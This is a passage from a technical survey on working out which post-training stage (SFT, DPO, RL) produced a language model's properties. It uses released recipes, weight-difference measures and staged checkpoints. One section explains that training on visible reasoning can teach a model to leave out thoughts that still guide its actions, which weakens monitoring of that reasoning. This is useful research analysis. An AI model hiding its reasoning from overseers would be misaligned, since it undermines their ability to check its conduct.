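DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 flagships both went through SFT, RL, SFT and RL, in that order, but their reports describe different starting points for the second SFT run. The Qwen team says it continued from the model produced by the first RL stage. DeepSeek says it fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, its pretrained model. Taken literally, this means that DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reads it that way. Some doubt remains because DeepSeek presents the four stages as one pipeline, which suggests that each stage continues from the last.

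If the third stage started again, then

W_R1 − W_base = Δ_second SFT + Δ_second RL

If it continued from the RL checkpoint, then

W_R1 − W_base = Δ_first SFT + Δ_first RL + Δ_second SFT + Δ_second RL

In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and reasoning that stayed in one language. It later removed mixed-language reasoning from the data for the second SFT run. If R1 has a component that keeps its reasoning in the language of the question, either stage or both could have produced it.

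If training continued from the RL checkpoint, the language reward could have built this component directly, and the filtered SFT data could have preserved it. If training restarted, the reward could have influenced the component only through the text the RL model wrote, and the filter would have removed much of the mixed-language text even without the reward. In that case, the component would have first appeared in R1's own line of checkpoints during the second SFT run or later.

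The restart is the more likely reading, because DeepSeek names a specific checkpoint and there is no obvious reason to write "Base" for a model that had already been through SFT and RL. Researchers can often avoid the issue by making a claim that is true under either reading, for example that the first RL run shaped the text R1 later trained on. The claim that the first RL run's weight changes are still present in R1 depends on the less likely reading, and anyone who makes it should say so.

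The same claim is safe for Qwen3 because the flagships' weights include the update from the first RL run, although later stages may have masked much of its effect. Two recipes that list the same stages can therefore support opposite claims about the same stage.

### Did the reward models read the reasoning?

A reward model can score a reasoning model's whole output or only the final answer. The difference matters for monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. If the reward model gives lower scores to reasoning that contains certain thoughts, training can teach the reasoning model to leave those thoughts out, whether or not they still influence what it does.

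DeepSeek answers the question for R1. In the last stage, the helpfulness reward took only the final answer into account, while the harmlessness reward covered the reasoning as well. If R1 has a component that keeps dangerous content out of its reasoning, the harmlessness reward is therefore a good candidate for its origin, and the helpfulness reward a poor one. (The second SFT run is another candidate, because its data came from filtered reasoning.)

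The Qwen team describes three kinds of reward for the last stage of the flagship models' post-training, which covered more than 20 types of task. Fixed rules checked things like format, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared the "response" with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored "responses" without a reference. The report doesn't make clear whether the two models also received the reasoning, because it uses "response" in two ways. In the list of tasks for this stage, special markers separate the thinking from the response, which suggests that the response is the answer alone. But in the description of the previous stage, the assistant's response contains an empty thinking block, so the response includes the thinking. Alibaba has to comply with Chinese content rules, which gives it a motive to train the visible reasoning too, but that is weak evidence that it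 did.

The rule-based rewards are clearer. Some checked whether the model had used the markers that separate its thinking from its answer, which requires the full output. At least one reward therefore depended on whether there was a reasoning section, though checking for markers doesn't assess what the reasoning contains.

Moonshot AI describes its reward models' grading criteria in more detail than their inputs. It used generative reward models, which are language models that grade outputs against written criteria, including helpfulness, relevance, a suitable level of detail and strict adherence to instructions. It applied them to conversations and to the work of coding and search agents. For agents, the reward models presumably receive more than the last message, but they could receive the tool calls without the reasoning between them.

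It would be wrong to infer that reasoning hidden from the reward model escapes training. Kimi K2.5's RL objective shows why. Leaving aside a correction for outdated samples and a penalty for drift, the update pushes the probability of every token in response j in proportion to

r(x, yⱼ) − r̄(x)

where r̄ is the average reward of all the responses to the same prompt. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5. Every token of the first and last responses becomes likelier and every token of the other two less likely, including the tokens of the reasoning. The reward may depend on the answer alone, but the update affects everything the model wrote.

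If a report states that the reward covered only the answer, readers can conclude only that RL did not directly penalize a thought for appearing in the text. RL could still have made the thought rarer because it tended to precede low-scoring answers. A researcher who finds that a model no longer writes down some kind of reasoning can't tell from the final weights whether RL penalized it directly or suppressed it indirectly in this way.

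### Instruction data in a "base" model

The starting point of post-training can be as unclear as its stages. Developers decide where pretraining ends, and several now include assistant-style text before that point, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. For Qwen3, the team used older models, including the math and code versions of Qwen2.5, to generate trillions of synthetic tokens, including assistant-style text. It then raised the share of synthetic and reasoning data in the second of three pretraining phases, which covered about 5 trillion tokens.

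A mechanism that already works in a Qwen3 base model may therefore have come from instructions that another model wrote, rather than from ordinary web text. If that other model was a chat model, its post-training is also a possible source.

The result of comparing a base model with its chat model can depend on which training the developer labels as pretraining and which as SFT. If a developer moved a million instruction examples from the start of SFT to the end of pretraining, keeping the learning rate and order the same, the final chat model could be identical. But the base release would now be the checkpoint after those examples, so a mechanism that the examples produced would be classed as "already present in the base model" instead of "added by SFT".

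The starting point is even harder to identify for Kimi K2.5. Before SFT, Moonshot AI trained the model on long documents, videos and long reasoning traces, using 500 billion tokens and then another 200 billion with longer inputs. The company released only the post-trained model, so outsiders can't check how much reasoning behaviour was present before SFT.

A researcher might try to use the older model as a substitute, since Moonshot AI released a base checkpoint with *Kimi K2* (2025). But K2.5 did not start from K2's final pretrained weights. It branched off from a "near-end" checkpoint and trained on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. If the released K2 base is the end of the original run, the difference in the language model's weights is

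W_K2.5 − W_K2 base = Δ_joint pretraining + Δ_mid-training + Δ_post-training − Δ_end of K2 pretraining

The last term has a minus sign because K2.5 never received that part of K2's training. A mechanism present in K2.5 but absent from the K2 base could have come from any of the first three terms. K2 could also have had the mechanism at the branching point and lost it before release, during the training covered by the last term.

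The number format can also change between the base and chat models. Kimi K3's quantization-aware training began with the SFT stage, so from then on the model trained with its weights rounded to a four-bit format. Any weight change in that stage would combine what the model learned from the data with its adjustment to rounding. The timing of the quantization-aware training also confirms that K3 had an SFT stage and implies that training continued after it. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes RL on general, agentic and coding tasks.

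### When a paper's table says "SFT"

Researchers who study released models have to call them something, and a convenient label can make a secret recipe look like a known one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, asked in which directions post-training changes a model's weights. The layers of a language model communicate through a running vector, the residual stream. Some weight matrices read from it and others write to it. For each layer, the researchers found the 50 directions in which the vector varies most and computed

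RSF = (share of the weight change in these directions) / (50/d)

where d is the number of dimensions, and the share is calculated from squared values. An RSF of 1 is what a change in random directions would give. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, an RSF of 2 means that these directions hold 2.4% of the change, so most of it still lies elsewhere.

Across 14 comparisons between a base model and a post-trained one, the average RSF was 2.08 for the attention layers' query and key matrices, which read from the residual stream. The average was only 1.10 for the matrices that write to the stream, for which the researchers used a different set of directions, those with the greatest effect on the predicted token.

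The paper sorts its post-trained models into columns headed SFT, DPO and ORPO (a method that combines SFT and preference optimization in one run). The SFT column contains the documented SFT checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, along with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two Qwen2.5 Instruct models and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Ruscio and Thompson justify the labels only by describing the models as publicly released SFT, DPO or ORPO checkpoints.

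The developers' own accounts contradict the label for four of these five Instruct models. When Meta announced the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, it listed SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. Meta's later paper, which prefers DPO to PPO, mainly concerns Llama 3.1, so its exclusion of PPO doesn't apply to the April models. For Llama 3.2, Meta described several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 Instruct models with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. Only Mistral's model seems to fit the label, since the company described it as fine-tuned on public instruction datasets.

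The error does little to weaken the paper's main conclusion, that the pattern is common to all late training, whatever the objective, because that conclusion doesn't depend on sorting the released models correctly. The pattern appears in all 14 comparisons. The researchers also trained copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, and the read matrices had an RSF of 6.91 after continued training on plain text, 3.52 after SFT and 3.74 after DPO. They found the pattern in the last part of that model's original pretraining too, with an RSF of 3.30.

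The labels would mislead someone who used the same figures to compare methods. The read matrices' RSF averages 2.16 in the SFT column and 2.42 in the DPO column, but four of the seven models in the SFT column had undergone preference optimization. RSF can't be used to detect this mistake, because a chat model that had been through DPO would look much the same as one that hadn't. In the two documented sequences, adding DPO barely changed the RSF of the total update, which went from 2.17 to 2.18 for Tülu 3 and from 1.71 to 1.70 for OLMo 2. OLMo 2's DPO update had an RSF of 2.67 by itself, but the SFT change was much larger and largely determined the total.

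In another of the paper's experiments, the label could lead to a wrong stage attribution. Ruscio and Thompson built a direction from the names of capitals, continents and chemical elements, halved the write matrices' output along it, and measured how far the log probability of the correct name fell. It fell by 3.43 in the Llama 3 base model and by 2.67 in the Instruct model. The Instruct model's recipe included DPO, but the column heading mentions only SFT, so a reader would naturally conclude that SFT made the model less sensitive to the edit by 0.76. In Tülu 3, where the stages are known, the fall was 2.65 after SFT and 1.94 after DPO, a reduction of 0.71 from the DPO stage alone. The results vary a good deal between prompts, and Tülu 3 is a different recipe, so this doesn't show that DPO was responsible in Llama 3, but it does make DPO a plausible cause.

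## Can the weights reveal which training method was used?

When a developer doesn't name the method used in a training stage, the weights may still contain evidence of it. The most promising evidence so far is update sparsity, the share of parameters that a training run leaves unchanged within some tolerance. If SFT changed nearly every weight and RL changed only a few, a researcher could tell the two apart by counting the changed weights.

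### Sparse and dense updates

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after a single stage, counting two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. Across ten models trained with RL or preference optimization, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, whereas SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the base model's weights were unchanged after about 8,000 steps of RL.

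Even at face value, the count wouldn't separate RL from DPO, because both fall in the sparse group. The paper's control runs break the link with SFT as well:

| Training | Data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | Unfamiliar | 6.8% |
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Near-policy | 91.2% |
| The same, repeated in rounds | Near-policy | 69.4% |
| DPO, Llama 3.1 8B | Unfamiliar | 6.8% |
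| DPO, Zephyr 7B | Unfamiliar | 7.7% |
| DPO after SFT, Tülu 3 8B | Near-policy | 81.4% |

Near-policy data is text to which the model already assigns high probability. SFT on such data gave one of the sparsest updates in the study, while DPO without it changed as many weights as ordinary SFT. These runs show that a sparse update doesn't have to come from RL, or a dense one from SFT. They don't measure how much near-policy data matters, because they also differ in model and settings.

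Training on familiar text should change the weights less, because in SFT the size of the gradient on each training token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.05 for a token at 95% and 0.95 for one at 5%. This can only be part of the explanation, because Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales small gradients. The penalty for drifting from the starting model seems to matter little. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with their measures for limiting drift and 68.8% without them.

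Real recipes include plenty of near-policy SFT. Some of Llama 3's SFT stages used samples from earlier rounds and may have left sparse updates. On-policy distillation could easily do the same.

### What rounding hides

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so any change smaller than half that gap rounds back to the old value. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO with a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, which is roughly how far Adam moves a weight in one step. If the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, about 60 steps in the same direction will shift a weight of 0.01 to the next bfloat16 value. Without that copy, each step is rounded away and the weight stays at 0.01. SFT often uses a learning rate ten times higher, which would reduce the 60 steps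 to six.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this explanation by repeating their training in float32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps between values. The models performed identically, but the sparsity was gone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate of an RL run, and most of the sparsity disappeared. The count therefore depends on number format and learning rate, which developers who keep their recipes secret rarely disclose.

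It also depends on how a researcher defines "unchanged". Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are only about 0.000008 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still pass as unchanged under a tolerance of 0.00001. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance a thousandfold, the unchanged share for one PPO model fell from 80.8% to 52.5%. Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one that amounts to asking whether the stored numbers are identical:

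|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |w′|)

By this test, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The ranges still don't overlap, but they are much closer than in the first count. One of the models at the low end of the RL range had trained for more than 3,000 steps. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that sparsity declines as RL continues, so a long enough run might fall within SFT's range.

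Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one attention matrix, 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with the 43% expected by chance. They conclude that the starting model steers RL towards certain weights, and that rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere.

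If they are right, the location of the changes depends more on the starting model than on the recipe. Mukherjee and colleagues found that even DPO and PRIME, an RL method, change many of the same weights. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59% also changed under PRIME, compared with 23% expected by chance. The studies also disagree on where changes typically occur. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in almost all layers, whereas *Sparsity Curse* reports that most RL changes are in the middle layers.

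To identify a training method from sparsity, a researcher would need the checkpoint from before the stage. They would also need to know the number format, the learning rate, the length of the run and how familiar the data was to the model. A researcher with all that information would have little need to infer the method from sparsity.

### A sparse stage inside a dense total

Suppose sparsity did identify the method perfectly. An outsider who has only the base and chat models would still struggle to use it. If SFT leaves 10% of the weights unchanged, DPO leaves 81.4% unchanged, and the two sets are independent, the share that survives both stages is

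0.10 × 0.814 ≈ 0.08

An outsider would find 8% of the weights unchanged, which is what SFT alone might produce.

The two sets of unchanged weights probably aren't independent. For instance, rounding makes large weights less likely to change in both stages, which would increase the overlap. But even with complete overlap, the total could not exceed the 10% that the densest stage leaves unchanged, apart from weights that happen to return to exactly their old value.

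A sparse training stage can be very hard to detect in the final weights when another stage has changed nearly all of them. Zhu and colleagues found that the SFT stage of Klear-Reasoner-8B, a public reasoning model, left 0.6% of the base model's weights unchanged, and the RL stage left 69.5% of the SFT model's weights unchanged. If the two stages' changes were independent, 0.4% of the base model's weights would remain unchanged after both. To detect the RL stage from that figure, an outsider would have to know that SFT alone had left 0.6% unchanged.

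A sparse total update is more informative. If 80% of the weights are identical in the base and chat models, no stage between them can have changed nearly all the weights, unless later training exactly reversed many of those changes. That would rule out a conventional SFT stage on unfamiliar data, but the update could still have come from RL, DPO or SFT on the model's own answers.

### How far the weights move

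The total size of the weight change is easier to measure than sparsity and less sensitive to rounding. In controlled comparisons, SFT usually moves the weights further than RL. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* reports much larger changes from SFT in every layer, and *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports SFT and distillation updates 10 to 100 times as large as RL updates. The first paper acknowledges that the pattern could reverse if RL made the larger updates.

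A survey of released models seems to point the other way. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruct versions. For each weight matrix in a block (one layer of the network), Wang computed

ε = ‖W_chat − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

and averaged the results. Mistral 7B v0.3, which Wang describes as mostly SFT, had an average ε of 0.006. Llama 3.2, described as having had heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had 0.110 for the 3B model and 0.156 for the 1B. Wang acknowledges that the models also differ in architecture and data, and that controlled studies would be needed to separate these factors.

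Other results in the same survey make the link with RLHF hard to believe:

| Instruct model | Average ε |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.140 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 1 2B | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.110 |

Mistral 7B v0.1 seems to have had only SFT, yet its weights moved about as far as those of Llama 3.2, which supposedly had heavy RLHF. Llama 3.1 and 3.2 had similar recipes, but the weights of Llama 3.2 3B changed more than twice as much as those of Llama 3.1 8B. Learning rate, amount of data and model size could all explain gaps like these. Before ε could count as evidence of a training method, someone would have to train the same base model with each method while varying these factors, and show that the methods' ranges of ε don't overlap.

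Wang also found that all 291 of Llama 3.1 8B's weight tensors had changed. The updates could still be sparse, because a tensor with millions of weights counts as changed even if only one of them differs.

Size and direction together may help with the coarser distinction between ordinary post-training and continued pretraining. Wang measured the cosine similarity between base and later weights, which is 1 when they point the same way. It was above 0.99 for the eight instruct models but between 0.53 and 0.75 for code and mathematics models that Alibaba made from Qwen2.5 by continued pretraining. A cosine of 0.6 in a supposed chat model would be reason to suspect that the developer had done much more than ordinary post-training. The continued-pretraining examples all come from one model family, so the boundary may lie elsewhere for other families.

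*Mitigating Forgetting* suggests another test, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when some of its weight changes are undone, rather than how large those changes are. The researchers trained one model by SFT and another by RL with the same learning rate and amount of data, then undid a random half of each model's weight changes. Average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 35.5% to 29.9% for the RL model but only from 29.3% to 28.4% for the SFT model. An outsider could do the same with the full weight difference between a base model and its chat version. But if accuracy fell sharply, they would not know whether the loss came from an RL stage or from an SFT stage whose weight changes were less redundant than those in this experiment.

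### Is an RL update close to rank one?

Any weight update splits into a sum of simple pieces by singular value decomposition (SVD):

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction v and produces one output direction u, with strength σ. The strongest piece comes first. The rank is the number of pieces with nonzero strength.

Cai and colleagues took the update from an RL run, kept only the strongest piece for each matrix, scaled it to the length of the whole update and added it to the starting model. They report that the result reached on average 99.17% of the fully trained model's reasoning accuracy. Models trained by SFT or distillation needed many more pieces, so the number required might indicate which training method was used.

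However, Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL and preference updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, and Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates under every algorithm they tried. These findings are compatible with those of Cai and colleagues, because rank counts every piece of an update, however weak, whereas Cai and colleagues asked which pieces are needed for the model to solve reasoning problems. For example, an update made of two pieces with strengths 1 and 0.01 has rank two, although nearly all of its size lies in the first piece.

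Their result is somewhat weaker than it sounds. They report it as a share of the trained model's accuracy, which includes accuracy the starting model already had. If training raises a score from 60 to 80 and the one-piece model scores 79.2, it has 99% of the final accuracy but 96% of the gain. They also stretch the piece to match the length of the whole update. A piece with a tenth of the update's squared length has to be scaled up by √10, or about 3.2, so the test model contains a much stronger version of that piece than training produced. Finally, the tests covered reasoning, so they are not evidence that a refusal mechanism, for example, would survive the same treatment.

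The bigger problem for stage attribution is again that an outsider sees only the total update. Suppose the SFT update has length 30, the RL update has length 1, and they are at right angles. The total has length √(30² + 1²), or about 30.02, and its strongest piece will probably come almost entirely from SFT. Wang's survey includes the Qwen2.5 Instruct models, whose recipe ended with GRPO, and tests how many of the strongest pieces are needed to rebuild their base-to-chat differences to within 5%. In 87 of 88 blocks, those pieces took more space to store than the block itself, which for a square matrix means more than half of all the pieces were needed. An outsider who looked for a rank-one total would have wrongly concluded that these models had no RL.

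A researcher who had the checkpoint from which RL started could run Cai and colleagues' test on the RL update alone. Someone would first have to try the test on SFT with the model's own answers, because that kind of SFT produces updates sparse enough to be mistaken for RL updates.

### Changes in the spectrum

Researchers can also apply SVD to the weight matrices themselves and compare each matrix's spectrum, its list of strengths, before and after training. Zhu and colleagues report that RL largely preserves the spectrum and rotates the strongest directions only slightly, while SFT distorts the spectrum and rotates those directions more. If SFT also makes larger updates, their size may explain some of this difference.

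He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found the same two patterns after instruction tuning, distillation on long reasoning, and RL. With the base matrix written as UΣVᵀ, they describe the post-trained matrix as

W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

The strengths in Σ all scale by roughly the same factor α, and the input and output directions undergo nearly the same rotation Q. To check the first pattern, He and Cao replaced the strengths in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with a scaled copy of the base model's. The model's GSM8K score changed only from 85.1 to 85.6. When they used strengths from a different base model of the same shape, the score fell to zero.

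The shared rotation is less surprising than it looks, because almost any small update would produce it. Let Eᵢⱼ be the part of the update that connects input direction j to output direction i. To first order, the rotations on the output and input sides differ by

(Eᵢⱼ − Eⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ)

which is tiny whenever the update is small compared with the strengths of the original matrix. The individual rotations can still be large if σᵢ and σⱼ are nearly equal. SFT, DPO and RL can all make small updates, so we should expect all three to show the pattern.

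He and Cao found one possible exception. In every distilled reasoning model they studied, the strengths of the attention output matrices grew more than those of the other matrices. They suggest that this extra growth makes the model more confident in a few tokens and less likely to end its answer early. If so, any model trained to reason at length may show the same growth, whether or not it was distilled. One could test this by training two copies of a base model to reason at equal length, one by distillation and one by RL, and checking whether only the distilled copy shows the extra growth.

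### Recovering the training data

Another approach is to try to recover the examples a model was trained on. If this worked, the stage might be obvious, since demonstrations, preference pairs and problems with checkable answers look quite different.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, developed a method called SELECT that searches a large collection of text for examples that could explain a known change in the weights. Let g(x) be the change that a small training step on example x would cause. SELECT looks for a set of examples with a large value of

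Σ g(x) · (θ_final − θ_start)

so that together they push the starting model towards the final one. It adds examples one at a time and repeats the calculation at points between the two models. For classification tasks, the final model labels the candidate texts.

The method requires the weights from before fine-tuning and a suitable collection of text. Morris and colleagues also assume they know the optimizer and the number of steps, although SELECT still beat random selection when they assumed the wrong optimizer.

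They tested it by training a fresh model on 1,000 selected examples. For GPT-2 medium on AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, accuracy was 80%, compared with 66% for randomly chosen examples and 88% for the model trained on the real data. Both gaps were wider on a task with 14 categories, where the accuracies were 60%, 40% and 88%. For Llama 3.2 3B after SFT on web documents, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2.3 with SELECT's examples, compared with 3.3 for random examples and 2.0 for the model trained on the real data.

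So SELECT finds useful substitutes, but they aren't necessarily similar to the original data. In the SFT test, the selected texts were at a distance of 1.329 from the real ones on a measure of difference in meaning, compared with 1.331 for random texts. Morris and colleagues attribute the small gap to the candidate collection, which already closely resembled the real data. In a separate check, they swapped the real examples into a selected set and the distance fell to 0.685, so the measure can detect when real data has been recovered.

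To separate stages, SELECT would need the checkpoint from before each one. With only the base and chat models, it would look for examples that explain the whole difference between them, and a single set of SFT-like texts might explain it fairly well even if DPO or RL had contributed. It would also need a version of g(x) for each method. Computing these would require candidate pairs of responses for DPO, and samples the model generated during training, along with their scores, for RL. A public collection of text is unlikely to contain either.

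Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, set an easier goal, which is to estimate the proportions of known kinds of data. Their method creates 15 artificial checkpoints on the straight line between the base and fine-tuned models:

θₜ = (1 − αₜ) θ_base + αₜ θ_final

At each one, it measures how strongly sample texts from each domain would push the model towards its final weights. A small network then converts these measurements into estimated proportions. To train that network, the researchers have to fine-tune the base model on many mixtures they choose, and they need labelled samples from the same source as the secret data.

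They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 small on 40 mixtures from each of four text collections, treating each category in a collection as a domain. The average error in a domain's estimated share was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. GPT-2's error was only about a third lower than the 15.4 points from guessing equal shares. Both models are very small by current standards, and each went through a single fine-tuning stage on 5,000 examples.

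Someone might adapt WARP by treating "SFT data" and "preference data" as the domains. One obstacle is that WARP interpolates along a straight line between the starting and final weights. In the earlier two-weight example, SFT moves the model from (0, 0) to (2, −2) and DPO moves it to (3, −1). The straight line from (0, 0) to (3, −1) stays more than 1.2 units from the SFT checkpoint, so WARP would measure the SFT data's push at points the model never passed through. Huang and colleagues leave open whether such interpolation works for pipelines that combine different objectives. A version for stages would also have to learn from complete multi-stage training runs with known recipes, starting from the same base model, and its users would need some evidence that the undisclosed recipe resembled those recipes.

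## What do releases with a checkpoint for every stage show?

A staged release supplies the intermediate checkpoints that outsiders otherwise lack. Researchers can run the same test on the models from before and after each stage and see when a behaviour or an internal property changed. Four model families support most of this work:

- Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 and has checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RL. Tülu 3.1 is a later 8-billion-parameter version with the same three stages.
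- OLMo 2 went through the same three stages, but the Allen Institute for AI also trained its base model and released the pretraining data.
- Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model with 8 billion parameters, has checkpoints after SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage, in that order.
- Olmo 3 has three branches that lead from a single base model.

Olmo 3 is especially useful because the institute post-trained one base model in several branches. The Think branch uses SFT on written-out reasoning, then DPO and RL. The Instruct branch starts from the Think branch's SFT checkpoint and adds SFT on direct answers, then DPO and RL. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the two branches share the first SFT run because it improved the Instruct model's mathematics and code without lengthening its answers. The RL-Zero branch starts RL directly from the base model, with separate versions for mathematics,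 code, instruction following and a general mixture. Ettinger and colleagues also released the data for every stage, and the code version of RL-Zero has checkpoints saved during the RL run.

*Coopshift* (2026) assembles a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint from each of seven families, including smaller releases such as SmolLM2, InternLM2 and Zephyr. For Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the aligned checkpoint is the one after DPO, so it can't be used to study RL. Some releases also let outsiders repeat the training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2's SFT, DPO and RL stages with the institute's scripts.

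### Where output diversity goes

Post-trained models tend to give more similar answers than base models when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this loss through 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from coding and summarising to stories and contested opinions. Their main measure turns each answer into a vector e that represents its meaning, and then computes

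diversity = average over pairs of answers of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

The table gives the average result as a percentage of the base model's diversity, calculated from the losses they report for each stage.

| Branch | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

The Instruct model's second SFT run raised diversity by 24 points. It started from the Think checkpoint, where the first SFT run had already reduced diversity to 38%. Diversity after both runs was still 38 points below its original level, so comparing only the start and end points would miss the second run's increase.

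The same method also had different effects in the two branches. DPO removed 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, and RL lowered diversity slightly in Instruct but raised it slightly in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SFT data. The reasoning examples for Think came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Think therefore had little diversity left when DPO began.

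This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The Instruct SFT run also had a different starting point and left out the reasoning, and the two DPO stages used different preference pairs. The evidence better supports the paper's more cautious statement that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with data composition than the conclusion in its abstract that data composition determines the collapse.

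Karouzos and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that reasoning before answering makes the answers more alike. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section so that the models answered immediately. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and by 32% on geometry problems, but the final answers remained about as similar as before. The narrowing therefore seems to be in the weights rather than the answer format, although the models had not been trained to answer without reasoning.

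Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. If a base model gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones, a model that always answers correctly will look less diverse. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, 83% of the drop remained, compared with 57–64% on mathematics. On the coding test HumanEval, less than 10% remained, so most of the diversity lost there was among wrong answers.

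RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, so this kind of RL was not enough to cause the collapse. It also improved accuracy much less than Think's training did. The RL-Zero models solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

### A different measure and a different answer

OLMo 2 has been studied with another measure of diversity, the branching factor. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as

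B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers and N is their length in tokens. A branching factor of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT. Two models, each trained once and tested on one task, can't establish that SFT matters less in larger models. Yang and colleagues suggest that both the recipe and the scale may matter.

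They also examined checkpoints from the open-source projects RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, where several methods each follow the same SFT stage. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO, the older RL algorithm, each lowered it further, to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's latest answers lowered it less. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from the name "DPO" or "RL" how much a method will narrow the output.

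Another of their experiments suggests how SFT could have such a large effect without building much new. The base model Llama-3-70B answered ordinary requests, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the next word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these interventions came near the start of an answer, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. A few typical assistant phrases were apparently enough to lead it into predictable text that it could already write. SFT may work partly by teaching the model to begin answers with such phrases, but this experiment didn't use the OLMo checkpoints, so it can't show that this happened in them.

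Variety of wording and variety of meaning can also move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think scored much higher than its base model on a measure based on the number of distinct words and phrases (0.80 against 0.23), but its stories were closer to one another in meaning (0.20 against 0.54 on their main measure). Which stage appears to have reduced diversity could therefore depend on whether a researcher measures wording or meaning.

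### Recall and the shape of the activations

Unlike diversity, recall in OLMo 2 7B changed almost entirely at one stage, SFT. The test in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* pairs several names with tasks, adds some distracting text, and asks which task belongs to one of the names. In the results given earlier, 136 of the 146 failures that disappeared over post-training did so at SFT. If the trials were independent, the drop of nine after DPO could be due to chance.

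The probe's accuracy and its agreement with the model also rose mainly at SFT. The correlation between the probe's and the model's rankings of the possible answers went from 0.37 to 0.67, which suggests that the model's output came to reflect more of the information the probe could recover.

RL on code reduced recall in Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch, where accuracy with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 training steps. RL therefore doesn't always leave recall unchanged, but this result doesn't conflict with the one from OLMo 2, where RL used different rewards and followed SFT and DPO instead of starting from the base model.

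This branch also shows a problem with tracking a mechanism across checkpoints. A probe trained on the base model and applied unchanged to later checkpoints fell from 86% to 71% accuracy, while probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 79%. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from the old probe fitting the new activations less well. A researcher who used only the unchanged probe would have overstated how much information RL removed.

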